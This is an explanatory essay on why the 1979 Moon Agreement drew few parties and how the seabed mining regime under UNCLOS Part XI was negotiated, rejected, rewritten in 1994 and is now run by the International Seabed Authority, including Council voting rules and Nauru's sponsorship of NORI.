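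Leigh Ratiner, the society's Washington lawyer, warned a House subcommittee against the treaty on 6 September 1979 (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). In an L5 News advertisement (1980), the society claimed that the treaty would prohibit private property and leave all investment decisions to governments acting through a single, undefined "Regime". Aerospace companies also bought advertisements. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reports that Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked the State Department to reconsider, and that Carter ordered a review. The treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but according to Henson (1980), *Moon Treaty Update*, by March 1980 five members of the Foreign Relations Committee had expressed serious reservations and no member of Congress had come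 out in favour.

The US government defended the Agreement at Senate hearings in July 1980. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that it imposed no moratorium on mining and did not oblige the United States to join any later regime. He also expected the common heritage principle to develop separately for the Moon and the seabed. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, described his attitude as "massive indifference". He thought lunar mining was technically feasible but far too expensive, and would have preferred to write the rules once there was something to regulate.

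Ratiner replied that investors would go by what "common heritage" had come to mean in practice, whatever lawyers thought it could mean. He proposed that the United States refuse to sign until the UN committee adopted a protocol defining the phrase in a way that protected American interests. When a senator asked whether the State Department could negotiate a good definition, he said no, but he thought that if it tried and failed, the Senate would at least find out before approving the treaty. Ratiner's office supplied this account, which L5 News published as *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), so it probably favors his side.

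Owen had conceded that the United States would not sign before 1981, and by then Ronald Reagan was president. *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982), a trade-magazine article reprinted in L5 News, reports that his administration had no plan to submit the Agreement to the Senate and that Carter's review committee never delivered its report. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because no president signed it or submitted it, although the encyclopedia article *L5 Society* describes a Senate defeat in 1980.

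The society's campaign probably mattered most because it helped delay signature during the one year when a sympathetic administration could have signed. Reagan's election would have made ratification very unlikely anyway, since his officials objected to the seabed treaty on similar grounds.

The United States' refusal to sign did not damage its chances of cooperating with other countries in space, though Jerry Grey, an engineers' spokesman, had warned that it would. In 1988 Japan, Canada and several European governments agreed to build a space station with the United States.

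### Why so few states joined

Critics often blame the phrase "common heritage of mankind" for the Moon Agreement's few ratifications, but the phrase alone probably doesn't explain them. UNCLOS applies it to the deep seabed and has about 170 parties, including China, Russia, Japan, India and every member of the European Union. The 1994 Agreement, which brought in most industrial states, kept the phrase. Those states had objected to particular obligations that came with it. The phrase may still matter in the United States, which remains outside both UNCLOS and the Moon Agreement and expressly rejected the Moon Agreement in a 2020 executive order on space resources, though American diplomats had supported the phrase in the 1970s.

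Modern Diplomacy's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) attributes the low membership to the open-ended promise instead. States that join do not know what regime they will get, so some governments fear the worst, and mining companies expect to be taxed for the benefit of poorer countries. Frosch similarly worried that early rules might fail to protect interests nobody could yet foresee. The risk to governments was smaller than this suggests, since a party can refuse the eventual regime and can leave the Agreement on a year's notice, as Saudi Arabia did. A company that had already paid for a mine faced a greater risk. It is also doubtful that a complete text would have attracted more states. The 1982 version of UNCLOS set out its seabed mining regime in great detail, and industrial states rejected it because they objected to those terms.

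The Agreement also offered states no immediate benefit. In *The Appropriateness of the Moon Agreement for Lunar Exploration and Use*, Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) consider the most logical reason so few states joined to be that there was no activity on the Moon, so states saw no need for a treaty about it. No spacecraft made a soft landing there between August 1976 and December 2013. UNCLOS, by contrast, gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 miles from shore, and navies and shipping companies rules on passage, so a government could want the convention even if it didn't care about seabed nodules.

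This explanation fits the widest range of countries. Argentina wrote the first draft and Brazil brokered the compromise, yet neither became a party. Most of the developing countries that were supposed to share in the benefits also stayed out, and it is hard to see why they would have feared the regime. Venezuela, which joined in 2016, indicated in 1980 that it would not sign unless the United States did. That makes sense if a share in lunar mining is worthless unless the countries able to mine take part.

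Lack of benefit is a weaker explanation for why few states have joined in recent years. If it had been the only obstacle, the return to the Moon should have brought new parties, but since 2013 three states have joined and one has left. Nearly eighty have signed the Artemis Accords, which include a clause in favour of extraction. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in July 2022 and gave notice of withdrawal from the Moon Agreement less than six months later, without offering reasons. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, infers that it wanted to be free to pass its own space-mining law and keep up with the United Arab Emirates. That is plausible, but signing the Accords does not require a state to leave the Moon Agreement. Most of the seventeen remaining parties have also signed the Accords, including Australia, Mexico, Peru and Morocco, and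 Australia has told the UN committee that the two are compatible.

The remaining explanation is that investors feared the Moon would get a body like the one then being negotiated for the seabed, with limits on production and a fund to redistribute profits. Several witnesses at the 1980 hearings said so. Marne Dubs of the American Mining Congress cited the experience of ocean miners, and Richard Darman of Harvard thought the central question was how likely the Moon was to get a similar regime. Their evidence was a forecast, because nobody had a lunar mine to finance. This explanation is a convincing account of what American politicians were responding to, but it cannot explain why the Soviet Union, which had no private investors, also stayed out, and it has little to do with Argentina.

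Fear of a seabed-style body mainly explains why the United States did not join. That fear was hard to rebut because the agreement promised a regime without setting its terms. Once the United States was out, most other states had reason enough to stay out because joining offered no benefit.

### The defence by Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland

Jakhu and colleagues argue that most criticism of the Agreement comes from misreading it or from ignorance of its history. In their view, the Brazilian compromise means that nobody may read the seabed's version of common heritage into Article 11. "Equitable" sharing does not mean equal sharing, and the text protects both the states that paid for exploration and those that could not afford to. The negotiators understood that mining could begin before the regime existed. A state that rejects the Agreement is left with the Outer Space Treaty, which strictly bans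 appropriation and gives no express right to use lunar material.

They are largely right about the text, as the 1980 hearings illustrate. Eilene Galloway, a specialist in space law, testified that the parties could model the lunar regime on INMARSAT, which ran satellite communications for ships and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. In the 1982 article, Mark Hopkins of the L5 Society proposed a similar voting system for a body governing space resources. He offered it as an alternative to the treaty, although Article 11 already allowed it.

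Their claim that mining is allowed before the regime exists is weaker, because it rests on an understanding among the negotiators and no sentence in Article 11 permits interim mining. Wedenig and Nelson think paragraph 5 can be read as requiring the regime first. Paragraph 8 is also a problem, because a company that mined early would have to act compatibly with equitable sharing before anyone had decided what an equitable share was. A careful bank might hesitate to finance that company, even if the company's lawyers expected to win.

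Jakhu and colleagues also try to reassure miners. In 2010 they thought exploitation might take 30 or 40 years to become feasible, and the regime another 10 to 20 years to negotiate, if it ever came. They point out that the conference negotiating it would be sovereign and could weaken the common heritage principle, as states did for the seabed in 1994, or drop it. This is a fair answer to an investor who fears a tax, but it would disappoint a developing country that joined to be paid. The Agreement fixes no minimum share, and Jakhu and colleagues note that the compensation for poorer countries need not be money.

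## How the seabed regime was agreed, rejected and rewritten, 1973 to 1994

The seabed rules that worried lunar investors in 1980 were still a draft under negotiation at the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973 and adopted UNCLOS in 1982. The United States refused to sign because of Part XI, which contained the seabed rules, and most other industrial states did not ratify. In 1994 governments rewrote Part XI to persuade these states to join.

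### What each side wanted

Developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77, wanted an international body that would mine the seabed itself, control any other miners it licensed, and distribute the royalties and profits among all states (Bourrel, Thiele and Currie, *The common heritage of mankind*, 2016). Industrial states wanted a "super registry" of national claims with very little power to interfere with mining companies.

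Neither side could easily accept the other's plan. A registry would have left the seabed to the few countries able to file a claim. Under the Group of 77's plan, a company that had spent years surveying a site would need permission from a body that was also its competitor. The group also linked the seabed to the New International Economic Order, a programme endorsed by the UN General Assembly in 1974 for shifting wealth and economic power to poor countries.

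States also divided by whether they exported or imported metals. Zaire and Zambia, which depended on exporting copper and cobalt, wanted a limit on seabed production, and so did Canada, a rich country that exported a lot of nickel. Importing countries, rich or poor, had reason to want these metals cheap.

In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, proposed that private companies mine alongside the Authority's own company, the Enterprise. To make this acceptable, he offered to help the Enterprise with money and technology. Two of the clauses that the United States later rejected came from this offer. The conference also treated the convention as a package. Naval powers would get secure passage through straits, and in return developing countries expected them to accept Part XI.

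### The bargain of 1982

The most elaborate clause protected countries that mined nickel on land. Under Article 151, which appears in IMOA's *Development of Resources of the Area*, a miner needed a production authorisation as well as a contract. Total authorised nickel production could not exceed the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before the first mine opened, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. If the world used 700,000 tonnes at the start of those five years and consumption grew by 3 per cent a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 126,000 tonnes. The Authority had to reserve 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, and no operation could produce more than 46,500 tonnes, leaving room for slightly less than two other mines of the largest size. The limits would have lapsed within about twenty years of the start of mining.

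A company also had to promise to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not get equivalent technology on the open market. The same promise covered developing states that took over a site meant for the Enterprise. The company could not use equipment from a supplier that refused to make a similar promise.

States would finance the Enterprise's first mine by lending it half the money interest-free and guaranteeing its loans for the other half. They would split this in proportion to their UN dues, which made the United States liable for about a quarter. Companies would pay $500,000 to apply for a contract and $1 million a year from the day it took effect. Once production started, they could choose between a royalty that rose from 5 to 12 per cent of the metals' value and a lower royalty plus a share of their mining profits.

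Finally, a review conference would meet fifteen years after commercial production began. If it failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments to the mining system. A year after three-quarters had ratified them, the amendments would bind every party, including any whose parliament had rejected them.

The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, though Turkey and Venezuela were mainly concerned about maritime boundaries. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), most of industrial western Europe and the Soviet bloc abstained, while France, Canada and Japan voted in favour. President Ronald Reagan pointed out that the countries that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross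 national product. Pardo had foreseen in 1967 that a majority of states might not include the ones able to mine the seabed.

### The American objections and the replies

Reagan announced on 9 July 1982 that the United States would not sign the convention. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he accepted most of it but listed his objections to Part XI, the first being that it would deter mining. The ceiling, the fees and the duty to share technology all made a mine less profitable. These terms would matter to a company deciding whether to spend money on research, even though Reagan conceded in the same statement that demand did not yet justify commercial mining and that nobody knew when it would.

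Reagan also thought the decision-making process did not reflect American interests. The United States would have had a seat on the Authority's Council as the largest consumer of the metals, but other members could have outvoted it on most questions. Supporters of the treaty could answer that the most sensitive decisions, such as how to share the revenue, required consensus in the Council.

The objection to the review conference was stronger. The US Constitution requires the Senate to approve treaties, and this clause could change American obligations without a Senate vote. The United Nations record of the final session describes a proposal that amendments should take effect only after every party had ratified them. The clause did protect existing contracts and the common heritage principle, and no amendment could take effect until at least twenty years after mining began. Other treaties also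 bind dissenting minorities. Amendments to the UN Charter, for example, bind all members once two-thirds have ratified them, but those two-thirds must include the five permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States can block an amendment. It could have escaped an amendment to Part XI only by leaving the whole convention.

Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer of private technology and to the possibility that national liberation movements would share in the benefits. The technology clause was narrower than critics often suggested, because it required a fair price and applied only when the technology could not be bought on the open market. But the transfer was still compulsory, and a company might not want to equip a competitor at any price. The convention also let the Authority share revenue with peoples who had not yet gained independence, though the consensus rule would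 have let the United States, as a Council member, block payments to any group it opposed.

The last problem was that future miners had no assured access. The conference had tried to reassure states and companies that had already spent at least $30 million on seabed work by protecting them as "pioneer investors" in a separate resolution. Later applicants had less protection. A qualified company could expect a contract, but the Authority would have to refuse it permission to produce once the ceiling was reached.

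James Malone, who led the American delegation, also objected to the principle behind these terms. In *The United States and the Law of the Sea after UNCLOS III*, Malone (1983) called the New International Economic Order a "socialist concept" and complained that common heritage had come to entitle every nation to a share of what other people's work produced. His complaint has some force against a claim to the miner's whole profit, but less against a charge for the nodules themselves, which no miner made. The United States had also voted for the 1970 Declaration, and Bourrel and colleagues note that President Nixon expressly recognised the common heritage principle that year.

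Some of Malone's critics thought the United States should sign the convention and then soften its terms in the Preparatory Commission, which was drafting the Authority's detailed rules. Malone replied that the commission could not change the convention's text. He was right, and it took a new treaty to remove the clauses he disliked.

### Claims outside the treaty

Congress had already legislated for mining without UNCLOS. A 1980 act let the US government license American companies to explore the deep seabed, while disclaiming sovereignty over it. West Germany, Britain, France and Japan had similar laws by 1982. But a national licence does not keep out foreign ships, so these governments needed to recognise one another's sites.

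On 2 September 1982 the United States, Britain, West Germany and France signed an interim agreement. It encouraged companies to settle overlaps between their applications and required the governments to consult before issuing licences or recognising each other's sites. Six weeks earlier, a British minister had told Parliament that his government was still examining the UNCLOS texts (Hansard, 1982). In August 1984 the four governments reached a broader understanding with Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Each of the eight promised not to license a site if another had already licensed it or received an earlier application for it.

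These arrangements strengthened the industrial states' bargaining position, because they no longer needed UNCLOS to keep their companies from fighting over sites. Malone also argued that the United States could keep the benefits of the rest of the convention without joining, since the rules on navigation and 200-mile zones were customary law. If he was right, developing countries had already given up much of what they hoped to trade for Part XI. Reagan proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone in 1983, which Malone presented as a sign of American leadership in ocean law.

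But a licence that eight governments recognised and most of the world considered invalid was poor security for an expensive mine. The Preparatory Commission declared in 1985 that it would not recognise claims made outside the convention. In 1987 it registered sites for India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, so France and Japan had a place in both systems. No Western consortium opened a mine, though low metal prices would probably have prevented this anyway. The industrial states could wait, but they had not found a satisfactory replacement for the treaty.

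### The 1994 Agreement

In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal talks on the disputed parts of Part XI. By then communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe, and many developing countries were turning towards market economics. The talks became urgent in November 1993, when Guyana became the sixtieth state to ratify UNCLOS, which meant the convention would enter into force on 16 November 1994. Almost all of the sixty were developing countries, and they would have had to pay for the Authority without the largest contributors to the UN budget. The industrial states also faced a deadline, because without an agreement the Authority would start work under the 1982 rules.

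The UN General Assembly adopted the new agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) reaffirms that the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind but changes most of the terms attached to it.

| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | A full set of organs from the start | New organs only as the work requires; a Finance Committee that initially includes the five largest contributors |
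| The Enterprise | States fund its first mine | States owe it no funding; it starts through joint ventures, and the Authority's secretariat does its work until then |
| Council decisions | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds, unless a majority in any one group of states is opposed |
| Review | A conference whose amendments can bind dissenting states | No such conference; amendments need the Council's approval first |
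| Technology | Companies must sell it if the open market fails | The Authority may ask companies and their governments to cooperate |
| Production | A nickel ceiling, with a quota for the Enterprise | No ceiling; commercial principles and world trade rules apply |
| Land-based producers | Compensation or other assistance for developing countries that lose exports | Assistance from voluntary contributions and from miners' payments left over after the Authority's running costs |
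| Fees | $500,000 to apply; $1 million a year from the start of the contract; fixed royalty rates | $250,000 to apply for one phase; an annual fee only once production starts; rates within the range for similar mines on land |
| Earlier claims | Pioneer investors register with the Preparatory Commission | Unregistered consortia that have spent $30 million also qualify, on terms no worse than the registered pioneers' |

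The change to the review clause is smaller than it looks, because an amendment about seabed mining can still bind every party once three-quarters have ratified it. But the convention requires the Council to approve such an amendment by consensus, so any Council member can block it. The Agreement also reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy in November 1994. This was the United States, though the Agreement doesn't name it, so the United States would have a veto over these amendments if it joined.

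Governments also used an unusual procedure, because the convention's method for amending Part XI depended on the Authority, which did not yet exist. They therefore called the new text an agreement on "implementation", although under several of its clauses, articles of the convention "shall not apply". Under Article 2 of the Agreement, states must read the two texts as a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails wherever they conflict. Article 4 makes any state that joins the convention after July 1994 a party to the Agreement too, and no state can join the Agreement alone.

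States that had ratified UNCLOS before the revision could sign the Agreement under a simplified procedure. Unless they objected, they would then count as having consented to it on 28 July 1995, a year after its adoption. The Agreement applied provisionally from 16 November 1994, even to states that had only supported its adoption in the General Assembly, unless they opted out. To enter fully into force, it needed the consent of forty states, including at least seven from a list of states with early seabed investments. Five of those seven had to be developed countries. Forty states had consented by August 1995, but the fifth developed country from the list, the Netherlands, did not consent until June 1996. The Agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996.

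### Who joined, and who did not

Industrial states joined quickly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* shows that Australia and Germany ratified the Agreement in October 1994, followed by France, China and Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997, but Canada waited until 2003. Germany and Britain had refused to sign the 1982 convention.

In June 2026 the International Seabed Authority (2026) counted 172 parties to UNCLOS, including the European Union, and 155 parties to the Agreement. The other 17, among them Egypt and Iraq, joined UNCLOS before the Agreement revised it and have never accepted the revision. They take part in the Authority's work under arrangements based on the Agreement, and in March 2026 the Authority wrote to each of them to encourage them to join the Agreement.

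The United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994 but has ratified neither treaty. It was a provisional member of the Authority for a few years, a status that had to end by November 1998. President Clinton sent both treaties to the Senate in October 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on them.

Americans still argue about whether Reagan would have accepted the new terms. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* maintains that the Agreement overcame each of his objections to seabed mining. This is broadly true, but the page also claims that a country can now ratify UNCLOS without accepting Part XI, and Article 4 of the Agreement rules that out. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* quotes Reagan's diary for 29 June 1982, which records his decision not to sign "even without seabed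 mining provisions". The entry is good evidence that his objections went beyond the list he published ten days later, and it helps explain why a revision limited to Part XI did not bring in the United States. For example, the Agreement did not change the payments that coastal states owe through the Authority when they extract oil or minerals from their continental shelf beyond 200 miles, a duty Malone had singled out in 1983.

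### Whether the revision saved the regime or emptied it

The main evidence that the revision saved the regime is who joined and when. Germany and Britain had opposed Part XI for more than a decade and became parties within three years of the rewrite. Without them and the other industrial states, the Authority would have had little money and few miners to regulate, while companies from states outside the regime held rival claims to the same seabed. The industrial states might have compromised later on better terms for developing countries, but metal prices gave them no reason to hurry, and the sixty early parties had little to offer them.

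Critics argue that developing countries gave up most of what common heritage had promised them in exchange for this membership. The Policy Center for the New South's *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea at Forty* (2024), a brief from a Moroccan think tank, argues that Part XI became a "convention for the rich". Egede and Charles also conclude that the Agreement weakened the principle in practice, even though the preamble upholds it.

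The brief overstates parts of its case. The 1982 text already allowed private mining alongside the Authority's, though the brief credits the Agreement with introducing it. The Agreement also dropped the fixed royalty rates and left new ones for later, rather than cutting royalties as the brief claims. The brief argues that states which had signed UNCLOS breached their duty not to defeat its purpose before ratifying it. This is hard to accept, because the General Assembly adopted the change with no votes against, and the United States, Britain and West Germany had never signed UNCLOS. The 17 members that never accepted the Agreement have a better complaint, since they work under terms they did not ratify.

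The deleted production ceiling would have protected Zambia's exports, but it would also have protected Canada's and kept metal prices higher for poor countries that import metal. Losing the Enterprise's funding and the right to buy technology was more serious, because these would have helped developing countries mine for themselves instead of waiting for a share of someone else's revenue.

Developing countries kept their right to an equitable share. The 1982 rates might never have produced any money, since the companies that would have paid them were staying away. But the concessions of 1994 have not produced any mining revenue for them either, because the Authority has still not approved a commercial mine.

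## How the Seabed Authority takes decisions and assigns mining sites

Every contract the Authority has granted so far covers only exploration. The holder may survey a site and test equipment there, and nobody else may explore it for the same kind of mineral. UNCLOS also gives a company that has explored a site priority over other applicants who want to mine it.

### The four bodies that decide

All 172 members sit in the Assembly, which elects the Secretary-General and the Council and adopts the budget. Each member has one vote. A decision of substance needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting. The convention's text, in IMOA's *Section 4. The Authority*, also requires that support to come from more than half of the members taking part in the session. If 120 members take part and 90 of them vote, a motion needs 61 votes, because 60 is two-thirds of those voting but only half of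 those taking part.

UNCLOS describes the Assembly as the Authority's supreme organ, but the 1994 Agreement leaves it little to decide alone. The Assembly can decide budgets, administration and other matters within the Council's competence only on the Council's recommendation. If it rejects a recommendation, it can only send it back to the Council.

The Council has 36 members. Under the 1994 text from the Centre for International Law, half of them represent particular interests, and most members belong to a "chamber", a group whose votes are counted separately.

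| Seats | Who fills them | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | States with more than 2 per cent of world consumption or net imports of the metals | Consumers |
| 4 | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | Investors |
| 4 | Major net exporters of the same metals from land, including at least two developing countries | Exporters |
| 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands, landlocked countries and those with large populations | Developing states |
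| 18 | States that balance the regions of the world | Developing states join the chamber above; the others have none |

Governments nominate geologists, marine scientists, lawyers and other specialists to the Legal and Technical Commission, and the Council elects its members. The Commission examines every application, drafts regulations and reviews contractors' reports, and it can decide by a simple majority. The convention provided for 15 members, but in 2022 the Council elected all 41 candidates. According to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026), 33 of the 41 attended the meetings in February and March 2026. They elected Sissel Eriksen of Norway as chair and Edwin Egede of Nigeria, co-author of the 2021 article on common heritage, as her deputy.

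The Finance Committee has 15 members, each from a different state. It advises on the budget, members' dues and how to share mining revenue, and it needs consensus on anything of substance. For now, the five largest contributors each have a seat. On the UN scale of dues, they are China, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. Because the Council and the Assembly must base financial decisions on the committee's recommendations, any one of the five can hold up the budget.

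### A Council vote in numbers

When the Council cannot reach consensus, it can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, unless a majority in any one chamber opposes the decision.

Suppose all 36 Council members vote on a proposal to penalise a contractor for breaking its contract. The proposal needs 24 votes and gets 33, but the three states against it all belong to the four-member investors' chamber. They are a majority of that chamber, so the proposal fails even though 92 per cent of the Council supports it. If one of the three switched its vote, the chamber would split evenly and the proposal would pass by 34 votes to 2.

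The rule helps developing countries much less, although they also have a chamber. If they held 14 of the 18 regional seats, their chamber would have 20 members and would need 11 votes to block a proposal. But any 13 Council members can already block one by denying it a two-thirds majority. The chamber therefore reduces the number of votes developing countries need to block a proposal by two at most, compared with a reduction of ten for the investors.

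The convention requires the Council to reach consensus on both revenue sharing and the exploitation regulations, so a single Council member can block either one by formally objecting. Greenpeace International (2026) counts 46 countries that want a moratorium on mining. That is well short of two-thirds of the Assembly, but any of them with a Council seat could block the regulations.

### Why a mining plan is hard to reject

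A different rule applies to a plan of work, the document in which an applicant sets out what it will do on its site. If the Commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council does not decide within 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved.

With all 36 members voting, rejection takes at least 24 votes, including three from each chamber of four and, in the example above, 11 from the developing states. If 34 members want to reject a plan and two investors want to keep it, the investors' chamber splits two against two. That is not a majority for rejection, so the plan stands. Two members of a small chamber can therefore save a mining plan, although it takes three to block an ordinary decision. The two investors may well sponsor contracts themselves, since a state qualifies for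 their chamber by having spent heavily on seabed mining.

The 1982 text protected applicants even more, because the Council could reject a recommended plan only by consensus, not counting the applicant's own government. A company that has spent years surveying a site reasonably needs some assurance that diplomats won't reject its plan over an unrelated dispute. But this protection also makes the Commission's opinion close to final. Seventeen of the 33 experts present in early 2026 could have recommended a plan that almost every government opposed, and two governments could then have stopped the Council from rejecting it. Nothing so extreme has happened, and the Council has never rejected a plan that the Commission recommended.

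If the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it under the ordinary rule.

### From sponsorship to contract

A company that wants to explore for nodules first needs sponsorship from the state whose nationality it has. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. A sponsor certifies that it takes responsibility for the company under the convention. A government can also apply in its own name.

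The company then submits data on an area large enough for two mines and divides it into two sites of equal estimated commercial value, which can differ in size. For example, a site of 60,000 square kilometres with 12 kilograms of nodules per square metre holds 720 million tonnes, and so does a site of 90,000 square kilometres with 8 kilograms per square metre. If the nodules are equally rich in metal and equally easy to collect, the two sites have the same estimated value. The Authority picks one as the reserved area, and the company may explore the other.

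This is like one child cutting a cake and the other choosing. It works fairly well even when the applicant knows more than the Authority. Suppose the company has secretly found that the smaller site has 15 kilograms per square metre, or 900 million tonnes. If it keeps quiet and the Authority in effect picks at random, the company gets either 900 or 720 million tonnes, an average of 810. If it redrew the boundary to make the two sites equal, it would get 810 for certain. So the company gains nothing on average by hiding the truth, unless it can predict which site the Authority will choose. The Authority also gets the survey of the reserved area for free.

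For the two other kinds of deposit, metal sulphides around hot springs and cobalt-rich crusts on undersea mountains, an applicant may offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of a second site. Most have offered the stake, so the reserved areas are almost all nodule fields.

The company also submits an assessment of environmental impacts and a programme of baseline studies, and pays a fee, now $500,000 for exploration. The Commission considers applications in the order they arrive. If the Council approves the plan, the company signs a 15-year contract and may later apply for extensions of up to five years each. It must report every year, train people from developing countries, and give back part of its site in stages if the site is larger than the rules allow it to keep.

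Every five years the contractor and the Secretary-General review the work together, but these reviews run late. The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists nine reviews that were complete or in progress at the end of January 2026, and only two were complete. One unfinished review was for a Belgian company whose five-year period had ended in January 2023. A British company's review was on hold because its parent company had gone bankrupt and the new owner had not yet submitted a programme of work.

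### Who holds the contracts

On 31 January 2026 there were 31 exploration contracts in force, 19 for nodules, 8 for sulphides and 4 for crusts.

| State holding or sponsoring the contract | Nodules | Sulphides | Crusts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Russia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
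| Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Belgium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poland | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechia, Poland, Russia and Slovakia jointly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cook Islands, Jamaica, Kiribati, Nauru, Singapore and Tonga | 1 each | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Governments and state-owned bodies hold most of these contracts. No African or South American state holds or sponsors one, although both continents had many supporters of common heritage in the 1970s.

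Seven of the nodule contracts are for reserved areas. The six countries in the last row of the table sponsor one each, and the seventh belongs to China Minmetals, a state-owned company. China and Singapore count as developing states for this purpose, so the rule that reserves sites for developing countries has also helped China, which has the most contracts.

Six of the contracts date from 2001 and have been extended twice. All six holders applied for a third extension, which would let them explore until 2031. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Council must extend a contract if the contractor has tried in good faith to fulfil it but, for reasons beyond its control, could not finish preparing to mine, or if economic conditions do not justify mining.

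### How a reserved area reached a Canadian company

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 21 square kilometres and 12,000 people, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). NORI holds a reserved area of about 75,000 square kilometres, some 3,500 times the size of the country. According to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, NORI has its registered office in Nauru but is a subsidiary of The Metals Company of Canada, as is Tonga Offshore Mining, which holds a similar area under Tonga's sponsorship.

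Whether NORI should have qualified depends on the meaning of "control". A company may apply for a reserved area only if a developing state sponsors it and that state or another developing state effectively controls it. In practice, the Authority has treated incorporation and regulation by the sponsoring state as sufficient control. If control meant ownership and the power to direct the business, NORI would be under Canadian control, so it could not hold a reserved area, and Canada would have to co-sponsor it even for an ordinary site. The Authority's reading gives the word "effective" very little meaning. But Nauru could never have paid for exploration itself, so under a stricter reading the site might have stayed unused.

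Kiribati's experience shows how much such sponsors depend on their partners. Its state-owned company, Marawa, had a service agreement with another subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian group. When the agreement ended in early 2025, Marawa asked the Authority to suspend its obligations until it found a new partner, and it was still looking at the end of the year. Until the agreement ended, The Metals Company had been involved in three of the seven reserved areas, and those three together are nearly as large as the United Kingdom. The convention limits how much seabed a single state may sponsor, but the limits apply only outside reserved areas, regardless of whether contractors share a parent company.

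### What a sponsor must do

NORI first applied in 2008, backed by another Canadian firm, Nautilus Minerals. Nauru worried that an accident could cost more than the country could pay, and in 2010 it proposed that the Authority seek legal advice. The Council put three questions about sponsors' duties and liability to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an eleven-judge part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg.

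In its advisory opinion of 1 February 2011, the Chamber held that a sponsor must use due diligence to make its contractor comply. This means making a proper effort, so a contractor's breach does not by itself mean that the sponsor has breached its duty. The effort must include laws, regulations and enforcement, because a private agreement with the contractor is not enough. A sponsor also has direct duties, such as taking a precautionary approach and ensuring that the contractor assesses environmental impacts.

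The Chamber applied the same general standard to rich and poor states. It feared that companies would otherwise register in countries with weak rules, as many shipowners do, and create "sponsoring States of convenience".

On liability, the Chamber followed Article 139 of UNCLOS, reproduced in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025). Under that article, a sponsor that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage its contractor causes. Suppose a contractor does $500 million of damage to a neighbouring site and can pay only $100 million. If the sponsor did its duty, it owes nothing and the neighbour bears the other $400 million. If the sponsor neglected its duty, it owes compensation only for the damage caused by that neglect. The full $400 million would be more than Nauru's economy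 produces in a year. The Chamber recognised that such losses could go uncompensated and suggested a trust fund to cover them.

The opinion reassured Nauru, and NORI signed its contract on 22 July 2011. Nauru did not pass its seabed minerals law until 2015, so it is doubtful that it met the Chamber's standard for the first four years. Such a small government may also struggle to supervise a foreign-owned company on which it depends for its place in the industry. The New Zealand news site Scoop reported that Nauru and The Metals Company revised their agreement in 2025, shortly after the company said it would seek its mining licence from the United States instead of the Authority. Greenpeace reads the new terms as evidence that NORI was preparing for mining outside UNCLOS.

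### The inquiry and the extension of 2026

The American application, by another subsidiary of The Metals Company, covers many of the same areas as the group's contracts with the Authority. In July 2025 the Council asked for an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. The Commission identified two contractors that needed attention, and in March 2026 the Secretary-General sent NORI questions and asked for answers by the end of May. NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions, and the Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session.

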